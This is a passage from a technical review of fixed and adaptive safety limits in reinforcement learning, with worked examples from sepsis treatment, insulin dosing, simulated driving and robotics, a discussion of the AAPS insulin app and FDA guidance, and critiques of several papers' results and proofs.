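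The algorithm also needs the information the doctors had. In one experiment, the 2018 evaluation work assigned each patient to one of 100 groups based on their current measurements, then trained a sepsis policy on the groups. Repeating the grouping from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A limit learned from such groups may be just as unstable, since patients who need very different doses can end up in the same group.

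In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment for this reason, and they reduced the bias with a technique called subspace learning. Their system offers several treatment options and identifies those that are rare in the data. A doctor must then decide whether a rare treatment is dangerous or just unusual, and may not be able to tell from the records.

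Experts can also share a mistake. Suppose every doctor at a hospital is so worried about low glucose that they give no more than 3 units to people like B, who need 7.3 at a reading of 220. The limit inferred from their decisions will leave B's glucose at 175 every time. More records from the same doctors will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Such mistakes can reinforce themselves. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit seen in later data, which then seems to justify giving the group less again. Zhao recommends testing on data from other hospitals and later years, because random splits of one dataset hide differences in medical practice. Comparing hospitals can expose a local habit, but if doctors everywhere make the same mistake, correcting it requires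 outcome data or a trial.

### Staying close to recorded practice

A designer can also use expert records without inferring why the doctors acted as they did. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent close to combinations of patient condition and treatment that appear in the records. A classifier called a *guardian* learns to tell familiar combinations from unfamiliar ones. During training, the agent receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unfamiliar combination, and the total penalty must stay within a set limit.

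Clinicians often give no vasopressor to mildly ill patients but rarely withhold it from severely ill ones. A dose cap allows withholding it in both cases, whereas the guardian evaluates condition and treatment together and can flag the second case as unfamiliar. This constraint makes the agent less likely to learn to give the sickest patients almost no treatment.

The guardian also discourages series of familiar actions that lead to patient states outside the records. A large volume of fluid may be common in a single four-hour period, but several in a row could leave a patient with more fluid than any patient in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method for learning from fixed records, lowers the estimated value of unusual actions but does not limit which states a series of common actions can reach.

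Some of the doctors' habits may be unsafe, so Yan and colleagues added two outcome thresholds from clinical guidelines: blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. These give the agent some protection that doesn't depend on the doctors in the dataset. But because the thresholds are fixed, they don't suit every patient. For some people with chronic lung disease, doctors deliberately aim for an oxygen saturation between 88% and 92%, because too much oxygen can harm them.

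The researchers used records of 18,923 intensive care stays, with 13 measurements and two doses for every four-hour period. The table compares three algorithms with and without the guardian. TRPO is a standard algorithm without safety constraints, and CPO also used the two outcome thresholds.

| Algorithm | Guardian | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No | 79% | 4.9% |
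| CQL | Yes | 91% | 5.5% |
| TRPO | No | Under 0.01% | No estimate |
| TRPO | Yes | 57% | 2.3% |
| CPO with outcome thresholds | No | Under 0.01% | No estimate |
| CPO with outcome thresholds | Yes | 55% | 1.4% |
| Doctors | | | 6.3% |

The fifth row shows the risk of relying on outcome thresholds alone. That agent kept more of its predicted oxygen and urine readings above the thresholds than the doctors did, but its treatments almost never resembled theirs. It chose doses for which the patient model had little or no data, so the model's predictions of safety were unreliable. With the guardian, the same algorithm chose treatments that doctors had used.

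Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.3% to 1.4%, but no patient received the agent's treatment. The two policies that almost never agreed with the doctors have no mortality estimate, which suggests that the estimate depends on cases where policy and doctor agreed. If so, it may favour small doses in the same way as the survival ranking. The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret, because 21% of the patients in the 2018 work, who came from the same database, died within 90 days. The researchers describe the guardian as an improvement for every algorithm, but estimated mortality rose slightly when they added it to CQL.

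They also prove that with enough records, the policy will probably stay in familiar territory for a chosen number of steps. The number of records must satisfy

$$N > \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c - \alpha)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guardian's region is wrong, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha$ are two settings for how much of the data the region may leave out. If $\delta$ is 5% and the settings differ by 0.01, the formula asks for only 13 records, which is implausibly few for learning a region in 15 dimensions. Standard bounds of this kind square the difference between the settings instead of $N$, and would require about 15,000. The dataset is larger than that, but measurements from the same patient are not independent. The proof also covers a polynomial classifier, while the experiments used a simpler approximation.

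Even a perfect guardian would not remove confounding in the situations that the data cover. If the records do not show why one patient received a vasopressor dose of 0.2 and a similar patient received 0.5, the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from who survived. Zhao likewise argues that conservative methods in general reduce extrapolation beyond the data but can't recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

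### Comparing the limit with doctors' decisions

Further analysis of old records can't settle whether a rare dose was dangerous or necessary. Zhao recommends several stages of testing after retrospective work, including a silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients without affecting their care. In a silent trial of a learned limit, the hospital would log every dose a doctor gives above the limit. Specialists who don't know the limit could then review each case and decide whether the dose was justified.

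If the reviewers approved most of the vasopressor doses above 0.11, the limit would be too low. If they judged many of them excessive, there would be a case for a controlled trial. The review would also show which patients need a different limit, so the hospital could adjust theirs before it blocked a dose they needed.

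## Changing the limit during training and operation

A limit that suits a patient today may be wrong next week. Suppose the woman whose glucose normally falls by 50 mg/dL per unit catches an infection. Infections often make insulin less effective, and one unit now lowers her glucose by only 40. Her largest safe dose at a reading of 180 rises from 2.2 units to 2.75. Raising her limit late does little harm, since 2.2 units still bring her to 92 while she is ill. It is more dangerous to lower the limit late after she recovers, because a dose of 2.75 units would then take her to about 43.

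Changes in one person's sensitivity over time are a separate problem from differences between people. If her sensitivity never changed, every new reading would improve the estimate of it, and she could keep one personal limit for years. Because it does change, old readings can make the estimate worse. For example, ten days of data from the infection give a precise estimate that is wrong once she is well.

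Changes in the machine can also change the safe limit. A delivery robot that must be able to stop within 10 metres, and whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, can travel at up to $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 10} = 10$ metres per second. If wear reduces the braking to 3.2 metres per second every second, the limit falls to 8 metres per second.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) defines a car's clearance as its distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. If the safe distance is 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs a gap of 35 metres. Those two constants may be too small among aggressive drivers and needlessly large on an empty road.

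During training, the limit may also need to change as the agent learns more about what is dangerous, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

### Spending a budget step by step

A simple way to make a limit adaptive is to spread a cost budget over the steps that remain. The allowance at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{T - t},$$

where $B_t$ is the unspent budget and $T - t$ is the number of steps left. The table shows the rule for a budget of 10 over 100 steps.

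| Situation | Budget left | Steps left | Allowance for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Step 50, after spending 8 | 2 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Step 50, after spending 2 | 8 | 50 | 0.16 |
| Last step, after spending 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The first three rows are reasonable because the agent has to be more careful after taking many risks and gets more freedom after taking few. The last row shows a flaw in the rule, which permits a single action with 80 times the original allowance after 99 careful steps. That action might be a crash.

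The remedy is to set each step's allowance to the smaller of $B_t/(T-t)$ and a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.2, the last action can use at most 0.2, and the agent leaves at least 7.8 of its budget unspent. The ceiling depends on how much harm one action may do, which the budget does not determine, so the designer still has to justify a fixed number.

The flaw is worse when each cost is either 0 or 1. The earlier budget allows 12 low glucose readings out of 288 a day, so the allowance starts at about 0.04. A low reading costs 1, so the rule forbids any action that would lead to one. If the patient has no lows, the allowance reaches 1 when 12 readings remain. The rule then permits all 12 to be low, which means an hour of low glucose at the end of the day. A ceiling below 1 prevents this, but it also forbids every low reading, so the budget no longer matters.

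### The Constraint Projection Safety Shield

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, builds a safety filter for simulated driving around this rule. At each step, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield works as follows:

1. The trained policy proposes an action, such as changing lanes.
2. The shield divides the unspent budget by the number of steps left.
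3. It multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller when traffic is dense or when its density has just changed sharply from the recent average.
4. It estimates the cost of the proposed action from how close the car would come to other vehicles. If the cost is within the threshold, the car carries out the action.
5. Otherwise the shield substitutes a fallback, the available action with the lowest predicted risk.
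6. It subtracts the actual cost from the budget.

For example, with 8 left in the budget at step 50, the threshold before the traffic adjustment is 0.16. If dense traffic makes the factor 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.08, and the shield blocks a lane change with an estimated cost of 0.12.

The factor never exceeds 1, so traffic conditions can only tighten the limit. But the published formula doesn't cap the threshold separately, so with 8 left at the last step, even a factor of 0.5 gives a threshold of 4.

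The shield guarantees that every action stays within the current threshold if the cost estimates are right and some available action always meets the threshold. The second condition can fail in ordinary driving. When a car is between a lorry and a barrier, for example, even the lowest-risk action may exceed the threshold. The condition is hardest to meet when the budget has run out, because only an action with zero cost is then acceptable.

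Under the same conditions, the total cost also stays within the budget. The published theorem assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, which is often false. In the 100-step example, the thresholds for an agent that never incurs any cost would add up to about 52, while the budget is 10. A simpler argument doesn't need this assumption, because the threshold is never larger than the remaining budget, so no single action can exceed that budget.

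Another theorem bounds the reward lost by using the shield. If the shield intervenes with probability at most $\eta$ at each step, and each intervention changes the reward by at most $\Delta$, the total discounted reward changes by at most $\eta\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\eta = 0.05$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1. The proof includes reward differences only at the steps where the shield intervenes, but an intervention can also change later rewards. For example, a car that brakes instead of merging is in a different place from then on, so its later rewards differ too.

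The experiments covered merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, each with four levels of change in the traffic. On average, the shield reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. However, the experiments compared the shielded policy only with the same policy without a shield. A shield with one well-chosen fixed distance threshold might have prevented as many collisions, so the results are evidence that shielding helps, but not that changing the threshold does.

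Some of the detailed figures also look unreliable. In the merging task with the strongest traffic changes, the shield reduced the collision rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The unshielded rate was 19.9% with the next-strongest changes, and it is strange that harder conditions made the unshielded car so much safer. Two of the unshielded car's minimum distances in this task, 12.31 and 19.92, have the same digits as its collision rates, 0.1231 and 0.1992, which suggests a copying error.

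The shield acts only on a trained policy, so it does not limit violations while the agent learns. During operation, it allows costs up to the budget.

### A comparison with fixed limits

A companion study by the same author does include a fixed limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, describes LILAC+, a safety layer for agents that continue to learn while they operate. It detects the current traffic conditions, forecasts the next ones and uses both to set three limits:

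- Limits on gaps and closing speeds, which become stricter when it expects denser or more aggressive traffic.
- A limit based on adaptation speed. The system compares how fast conditions will change with the largest recent change it handled without resorting to its fallback, and tightens its limits if the coming change is faster.
- A limit on the cost of each action, based on the unspent budget.

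An action has to satisfy all three. The budget limit is roughly

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R_t + \beta \max(0, \rho_t - 1)}.$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of steps left, $R_t$ is the predicted risk, $\rho_t$ is the speed of the coming change divided by the speed the agent can handle, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose the allowance based on the budget alone is 0.16 and the risk term $\alpha R_t$ is 1. If conditions are about to change 1.5 times as fast as the agent can handle and $\beta$ is 2, the last term is also 1. The allowance is then a third of 0.16, or about 0.05.

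The main test used the merging task with strong changes in traffic. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Limits | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed limits prevented 97% of the violations. Changing the limits prevented about two-thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by a further 8%. The adaptive agent kept less distance from other vehicles overall than the agent with fixed limits, so it was not simply more cautious everywhere. This is some evidence that stricter fixed limits would not have had the same effect, but a test with several fixed settings would show more clearly how much of the improvement came from adapting.

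The adaptive agent's detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, but a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. Tomashevskiy warns that the limits may be wrong if the system misjudges the current conditions, or if they change suddenly in a way the forecaster cannot predict.

LILAC+ discourages violations during learning through the agent's training objective and a filter on individual actions. Violations can still occur because the budget permits some, and the filter's guarantee holds only when a safe action is available.

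Tomashevskiy's later work on forecasting, from September 2026, plans further ahead. It summarises the traffic conditions in each episode, forecasts them for at least ten episodes and uses conformal prediction to allow for error in the forecast. It then makes a deliberately low estimate of the car's clearance and looks for actions that keep even this estimate above a margin. In simulation, this substantially reduced collisions, including when traffic changed more than it had in training. The method assumes that conditions follow a pattern from one episode to the next, so it would not predict an accident that suddenly blocked a lane. It is designed to keep the probability of a violation low but does not rule violations out.

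### Starting loose

During training, the designer has to choose whether to tighten or loosen the limit over time. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that scheduling the safety budget can reduce violations. In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the agent extra budget early on, because strict limits from the beginning had made exploration inefficient. The extra budget allows more violations early in learning, but it shrinks until the agent meets the intended cost limit at the end.

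An air hockey experiment from 2024 showed why a strict limit can backfire. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm with three joints to hit a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or exceeding its joint limits. The agent had a model of how the arm moved, but it had to learn from experience which states would lead to a violation. It did so by predicting the total future violation from each state:

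$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \max(k(s_t), 0) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The function $k$ is positive when the arm breaks a rule and measures the size of the violation, while $\gamma$ gives later violations less weight. To allow for uncertainty, the method averages the worst part of the predicted distribution of future violations and adjusts the agent's actions to keep this average below a threshold, $\delta$. The threshold limits predicted violations rather than the size of an action, so a fast swing in the middle of the table might be acceptable while a slower one near the edge is not.

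No state would pass a threshold of zero, because the neural network always predicts slightly more than zero. When Günster and colleagues fixed the threshold $\delta$ at a small value, the agent explored little and improved slowly. It also gathered too little experience to learn where violations happen, so it took longer to become safe. With a large fixed value, it explored freely but committed more violations.

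The adaptive version compares the actual cost with a budget after each episode, then lowers $\delta$ if the cost was over budget and raises it if the cost was under. In the air hockey task, $\delta$ started high, which encouraged exploration, and then settled at a lower value. The adaptive version balanced learning and safety better than the fixed values tested.

The adaptive threshold fails if the agent cannot meet the budget. In another task, the agent had to move a cart to a target while keeping a pole upright on it. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, which it could not meet, $\delta$ fell towards zero and the agent balanced the pole at the starting point without heading for the target. A method based on a Lagrange multiplier worked better with unrealistic budgets because it has no explicit limit to tighten. Günster and colleagues note that where safety is critical, it may be better for the agent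 to fail by stopping.

Their method needs violations during learning because the agent has to visit unsafe states to find out where they are. It stores this unsafe experience separately so that later, safer experience does not displace it. Unsafe exploration is acceptable in a simulator, but they say it still makes training directly on real robots difficult.

### Starting tight

When every failure has serious consequences, it makes more sense to start with a tight limit and loosen it. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots within a small region around the normal standing pose, and they expand this region during training. If the robot leaves the region, a separate recovery controller steers it back. The researchers also prove a bound on the gap between the agent's performance with and without the recovery controller, and this gap shrinks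 as the region grows.

The full method reduced training falls by a factor of 255, 43 or 21, depending on the robot, compared with PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. Its final performance was equal or better. The method tries to make falls rare but does not forbid them, and it requires an existing recovery controller. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

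The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. In the air hockey task, the threshold fell during training, so the agent could accept less predicted risk, but the part of the table its arm could use shrank only at first and then grew as the agent learned which states were safe. Insulin dosing calls for a tight limit at the start, raised in small steps for a new patient, because no patient should suffer severe low blood sugar to teach an agent where it begins.

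How loose a limit can safely be depends on the task. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tested different safety budgets on simulated trains. In one version of the task, a budget of 0.1 led to an average of 124 crashes during training, while a budget of 0.001 led to 0.3 and lowered the final return by only about 8%. In another version, the agent never crashed with any budget from 0.1 down to a billionth, and its return hardly changed, so testing that version alone would not have shown that 0.1 could be unsafe.

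### Scaling actions down as predicted cost rises

The methods described so far compare a cost with a threshold. A method that first appeared in October 2025 instead shrinks an action smoothly as its predicted cost rises. In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026) train one network to earn reward and a second, the *regulator*, to multiply each component of the proposed action by a number between 0 and 1. The regulator receives the higher of two critics' estimates of the action's future cost. For a robot with several joints, it can reduce the torque on one and leave the others almost unchanged.

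For an action with one component, the regulator looks for the scaling factor $x$ that minimises

$$w_1\, Q_c(s, xa) - w_2 \log x.$$

$Q_c$ is the predicted cost of the scaled action, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive. The first term favours small actions when large ones have a high predicted cost. The second grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero, which stops the regulator from reducing the robot's actions to zero.

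Suppose the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, and the full action would cost $q$. The best factor is then $w_2/(w_1 q)$, or 1 if that is smaller. With $w_2/w_1 = 0.5$, the regulator leaves an action with a predicted cost of 0.25 unchanged, halves one with a cost of 1 and reduces one with a cost of 5 to a tenth. Both reduced actions then have a predicted cost of 0.5. In this simple case, the ratio of the weights acts as a fixed threshold on predicted cost, even though the cap on the action varies. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing a threshold, and Dawood and colleagues found that the results depended on tuning the weights well.

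The method assumes that smaller actions are safer and that doing nothing is safer than a large action. This is reasonable for motor torques that could damage a joint, but wrong for a car that needs to brake hard or an arm that would drop a heavy load without torque. A smaller insulin dose reduces the risk of low blood sugar, but someone with type 1 diabetes who gets almost no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill.

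Dawood and colleagues tested the regulator on five simulated robots that incurred a cost whenever they moved too fast, which suits a method based on smaller actions. They combined it with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and ran each version three times. Their headline result of up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods comes from comparing the TD3 version with one of the least safe of those methods on a two-legged robot. Compared with the safest earlier method on each task, the TD3 version had 1.15 to 12.8 times fewer violations.

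The regulator did not always outperform other methods on both violations and reward. On the two-legged robot, the SAC version had about twice as many violations as the Safety Editor method but earned nearly three times the reward. On Ant, the TD3 version had far fewer violations than the SRCPO method but earned 41% less reward.

The method's formal goal was a cost budget of zero, but it allows violations during training because its critics have to learn what incurs a cost. In one set of training runs, the total cost had reached 412 after a million steps and was still rising. Adding sensor and motor noise to imitate a real robot raised it to as much as 849.

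## Keeping a changing limit within safe bounds

Every personal or adaptive limit depends on an estimate, and a bad estimate can make the limit more dangerous than a fixed one. For example, an estimate of 40 instead of 50 raised A's limit to 3.75 units. Estimates go wrong for several reasons, and the system's records often show the cause.

### Too little data at the start

Suppose A's first three doses give sensitivity estimates of 40, 62 and 47, which vary because of snacks and sensor errors, and the system uses the average so far. The limit at 220 starts at 3.75 units, drops to 2.9 and settles near 3. A limit that jumps after each new dose is a sign of too little data.

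With few data, a flexible model can even get the direction of an effect wrong. People take more insulin with larger meals, so a model may learn that glucose is higher after larger doses. A system that relied on it could give more insulin to someone whose glucose was falling. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, designed a model that rules this out, for people who inject insulin several times a day. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Its forecast is the sum of a straight-line part and a flexible part. If $a_u$ is the slope of the straight-line part as insulin increases, the fitted model must satisfy

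$$a_u < -M,$$

where $M$ is an upper bound on how steeply the flexible part can rise. If the flexible part can add at most 4 mg/dL per unit of insulin, the straight-line part must fall by more than 4 per unit, so the total always falls. A matching rule makes predicted glucose rise with carbohydrate.

These rules fix the direction of each effect but not its size. An estimate of 40 for A passes, and so would an estimate of 4, which would give a limit of 37.5 units at 220. Cai and colleagues also limit the dose directly. A meal dose can be at most 20 units and can differ from the previous dose for the same meal by at most 3, and a further cap allows for active insulin. (As printed, the formula for the second rule requires a change of exactly 3 units every time, which is presumably a mistake.)

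In a test on ten virtual adults whose carbohydrate counts were wrong by up to 30%, the system kept glucose in range 90.1% of the time after two days of data, compared with 85.9% for a standard calculator that used each patient's true settings. Neither method caused much low glucose. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the fixed bounds contributed.

### A change the estimate misses

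An estimate based on past doses lags behind changes in the person's sensitivity. Suppose the system averages the last ten doses, and the woman recovering from an infection has her sensitivity return from 40 to 50. Two doses after her recovery, the estimate is still 42. Her limit at 180 is then 2.6 units, which would lower her glucose to 49.

Her recorded glucose would keep ending lower than forecast. If errors in either direction are equally likely and independent, the chance of eight low results in a row is 1 in 256, so such a run would be strong evidence of a change. But waiting for eight would expose her to several lows, so a cautious system lowers the limit after two or three and requires more evidence before raising it.

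### Data that the limit itself produces

A wrong limit can also produce data that seem to confirm it. Suppose A takes the mistaken limit of 3.75 units at 220, feels ill as glucose falls, and eats just enough to stop the fall at 70. The recorded drop is 150 after 3.75 units, or 40 per unit, which matches the mistaken estimate. Any other estimate that was too low would seem to be confirmed in the same way, because the system chose the limit to bring glucose to 70. Logging rescue food would expose the error, as would a pattern of snacks soon after doses at the limit.

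A limit that is too low is also hard to detect, but for a different reason. If B never receives more than 3 units, the records cannot show how B would respond to a larger dose. Many doses exactly at the limit, followed by glucose that stays high, suggest that the limit is too low.

### False readings

A false reading makes the limit wrong even if the estimated sensitivity is right. If A's glucose is 180 but the sensor shows 220, the limit is 3 units, and a dose that large lowers A's glucose to 30. Sensor drift can also distort the sensitivity estimate. If the readings drift up by 10 while one unit lowers A's glucose by 50, the recorded fall is only 40.

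A failing glucose sensor may repeat the same value, show jumps faster than glucose can change, or disagree with a finger-prick test. A second check helps little if it uses the same sensor. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the agent and the checks that reject insulin at low readings both depend on the glucose sensor, so a false high reading could cause errors in both.

Someone could also falsify the readings. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on agents trained under a cost budget. A simulated ball or car had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries while an attacker made limited changes to the agent's observations. The table gives the average safety cost with true observations and then with observations falsified by a form of attack that builds up over time.

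| How the agent trained | Ball, circling | Ball, running | Car, circling | Car, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.8, then 75.4 | 4.6, then 241.5 | 0.2, then 2.7 | 0, then 30.8 |
| With random noise | 1.4, then 72.8 | 0, then 140.4 | 0.5, then 38.4 | 0, then 34.5 |
| Against an attacker | 0.8, then 25.3 | 0, then 29.3 | 3.7, then 2.8 | 0, then 0.4 |
| TCRL | 0, then 3.8 | 0, then 1.6 | 0, then 2.4 | 0, then 0.2 |

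Random noise gave little protection, and the circling car did much worse with it than with no defence. Training against an attacker helped far more. TCRL, the new method, had the lowest cost on every task when observations were false, although its lead on the circling car was much smaller than the spread of the results.

The test also used the kind of false readings that TCRL was designed to resist. When the readings were instead falsified only to raise costs, agents trained on that kind of falsification had lower costs than TCRL on all four tasks. A defence against one kind of false reading may therefore be weaker against others.

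TCRL evaluates each state using the worst action the policy might choose if the observation were wrong by up to a set amount. If a glucose sensor could be off by 40, for example, a patient at 180 might appear to be at 220, so training would count the cost of the dose the agent would give at 220. When Xu and colleagues removed this part, the average cost rose on every task, to between 4.8 and 27.6. The method's other part, a pair of constraints on the pattern of rewards, mainly helped the agent earn more reward.

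When the falsification was designed to raise costs, the undefended circling ball's average cost rose from 7.8 to 76.4, but its average reward also rose, from 808 to 904, so a designer who watched only the reward could have missed the danger. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), which studies disturbances to the environment, likewise notes that an adversary can focus on breaking the constraint instead of reducing the reward.

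### An outer bound for A and B

An *outer bound* is a fixed ceiling on a limit that can change. If $\hat{u}$ is the personal limit and $U$ is the outer bound, the system permits at most

$$u = \min(\hat{u},\ U).$$

An outer bound of 3 units at 220 lowers A's mistaken limit from 3.75 to 3, so A ends at 70 instead of 33. It also lowers B's correct limit from 10 to 3, so B, who needs 7.3 units, ends at 175, no better than under the shared cap the system was supposed to replace.

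One remedy is to raise a person's bound once there is enough evidence that doses close to it are safe for them. For instance, the bound might rise by half each time they have had 20 such doses without a low reading or rescue food. B's bound would go from 3 to 4.5, then 6.75, then 10.1. At two such doses a day, B would wait a month for a full correction.

Some of the evidence for a limit should come from outside the system, because data collected under a mistaken limit can make that limit look correct. If patient A took about 34 units of insulin a day before the system took over and patient B took about 113, those totals would support a wider bound for B but not for A.

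The alternative is to require human approval for doses above the bound. The system gives B 3 units and asks B before giving the other 4.3. B can then have a full correction on the first day, but would have to approve almost every one, and people who see the same request several times a day may stop checking it. Approval is more useful when requests are rare, and when the person has information that the system lacks, such as a finger-prick reading. A designer could also combine the two by requiring approval for B's larger doses until there is enough evidence to widen the bound.

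### The limits in an open-source insulin app

AAPS, an open-source phone app that controls an insulin pump, uses versions of both remedies. It follows written rules instead of a trained policy, but it adapts to each user within bounds.

A feature called Autosens measures how far recent glucose has departed from the app's predictions and expresses the user's need for insulin as a percentage of normal. By default, this percentage stays between 70% and 120%, so the app can reduce doses further than it can increase them. Suppose A's settings contain the correct sensitivity of 50. The mistaken estimate of 40 corresponds to 125%, which the app would cut to 120%. To bring A from 220 to a target of 110, it would then calculate a dose of 2.64 units instead of 2.2, and A's glucose would fall to 88. An error of this size does little harm because the target is well above 70.

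The original version of Autosens compares data from the last 8 hours and the last 24, and uses whichever shows the user as more sensitive to insulin. It can therefore lower doses as soon as the shorter period shows a change, but raises them only when both periods support it. Changing the cannula, the small tube that carries insulin under the skin, removes this protection for a while because it resets doses to 100% of normal, even for someone who was at 80%.

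These bounds would be too narrow for B if the settings were badly wrong. Starting from a sensitivity of 50, Autosens could go no lower than about 42, but B's sensitivity is 15. A separate tool, Autotune, slowly adjusts the settings themselves using weeks of history. The system can therefore make a small adjustment from a few hours of data, but a large one takes much longer.

The app also limits active insulin and stops adding insulin above that limit. The documentation suggests a starting limit of the user's average meal dose plus three times the highest hourly background rate, which is 8 units for someone who takes 5 units per meal and 1 unit an hour. Users can change the limit, but only up to a ceiling in the code. AAPS's *OpenAPS features*, an older documentation page, lists lower ceilings than the current ones.

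| Type of user | Active insulin, older ceiling (units) | Active insulin, current ceiling (units) | Largest single dose (units) | Highest background rate (units an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Teenager | 7 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Adult | 12 | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 25 | 30 | 25 | 12 |
| Pregnant | 40 | 70 | 60 | 25 |

The ceiling on a child's active insulin has more than doubled between versions, so anyone who borrows one of these numbers should record its version. The ceilings must also allow for large meals, so they are far too high to protect A from a wrong correction. Without food, even 5 active units would lower A's calculated glucose from 220 to below zero. The ceilings mainly stop gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in the settings.

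Small automatic doses have a tighter limit. Each can be no larger than the smallest of three amounts:

- the background insulin for a set period, 30 minutes by default
- half the insulin that the app calculates the user needs
- the amount left before the user reaches the limit on active insulin

If half of A's 34 daily units are background insulin, the first amount is about 0.35 units. A correction of 2.2 units would then take at least seven doses, five minutes apart. New readings during that half hour could reveal a sensor fault, although the insulin would not yet have had its full effect.

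When the app detects duplicate readings, it falls back to a mode that can reduce background insulin but can raise it only to make up for insulin withheld earlier. The app allows small automatic doses around the clock only if it classes the sensor as reliable, because noisy readings can look like a rapid rise in glucose.

New users must approve every change themselves. The app suggests a background rate, which the user can accept or ignore, and the suggestion expires after about nine minutes. Users unlock automatic control by completing a series of objectives. The documentation describes these rules but gives no measurement of how many dangerous doses they prevent.

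### What regulators recommend

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on devices that adjust treatment automatically from a patient's measurements. It covers automated insulin delivery, and its recommendations are not binding. It suggests that manufacturers consider several kinds of limit:

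- upper and lower limits on delivery
- a limit on the total over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to
- a limit on the rate of change
- a limit on how far the result may overshoot or undershoot

The guidance also recommends warning the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the goal. This warning would identify B, whose doses stay at the outer bound while glucose remains high.

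A device that controls glucose well can hide an illness. If A develops an infection and the system keeps glucose normal by giving more and more insulin, no glucose alarm will sound. The FDA therefore recommends showing users how much the device is delivering and has delivered. It also recommends logging mode changes, human interventions and other information that investigators would need after an accident.

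Automatic control should start only when the device has enough information about the patient. After a fault, the device should enter a fallback mode and display the reason. For example, a pump whose sensor disconnects might continue at a preset rate. The design has to allow for the time a person needs to respond. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, since its count of active insulin would otherwise omit doses given by hand. For controllers that use machine learning, the guidance recommends that manufacturers describe the model, how they trained it and how well their data represent the intended patients. It leaves more specific advice to discussions with the agency.

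FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that change after they reach the market. A manufacturer can submit an optional plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. In a webinar on an earlier version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that a change needs no new submission if it follows the methods in an authorised plan and meets performance criteria set in advance. A change outside the plan usually needs a new submission. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, plans can include automatic updates and adaptations to a single patient, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

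A plan for an adaptive insulin limit might allow adjustments from 70% to 120% and state how much data each change requires and which tests it must pass. Raising the top of the range to 150% would then fall outside the plan.

### The order of checks

A system can apply these safeguards to each proposed dose in a fixed order:

1. It reduces the dose to the outer bound if necessary. This check uses no learned estimate, so an estimation error cannot weaken it.
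2. It checks that the readings are recent, plausible and not repeated. This comes before any check of confidence because a sensor stuck on one value produces very consistent data, which can make a bad estimate look precise.
3. It checks whether there is enough evidence about the person. If not, it uses a cautious starting limit or withholds its advice, as the propofol and ketamine system does.
4. It calculates the personal limit from the highest plausible sensitivity and reduces the dose again if necessary. If the personal limit is above the outer bound, it can ask a person to approve a larger dose.
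5. If the data fail a check or no limit is available, it switches to the fallback and alerts someone.

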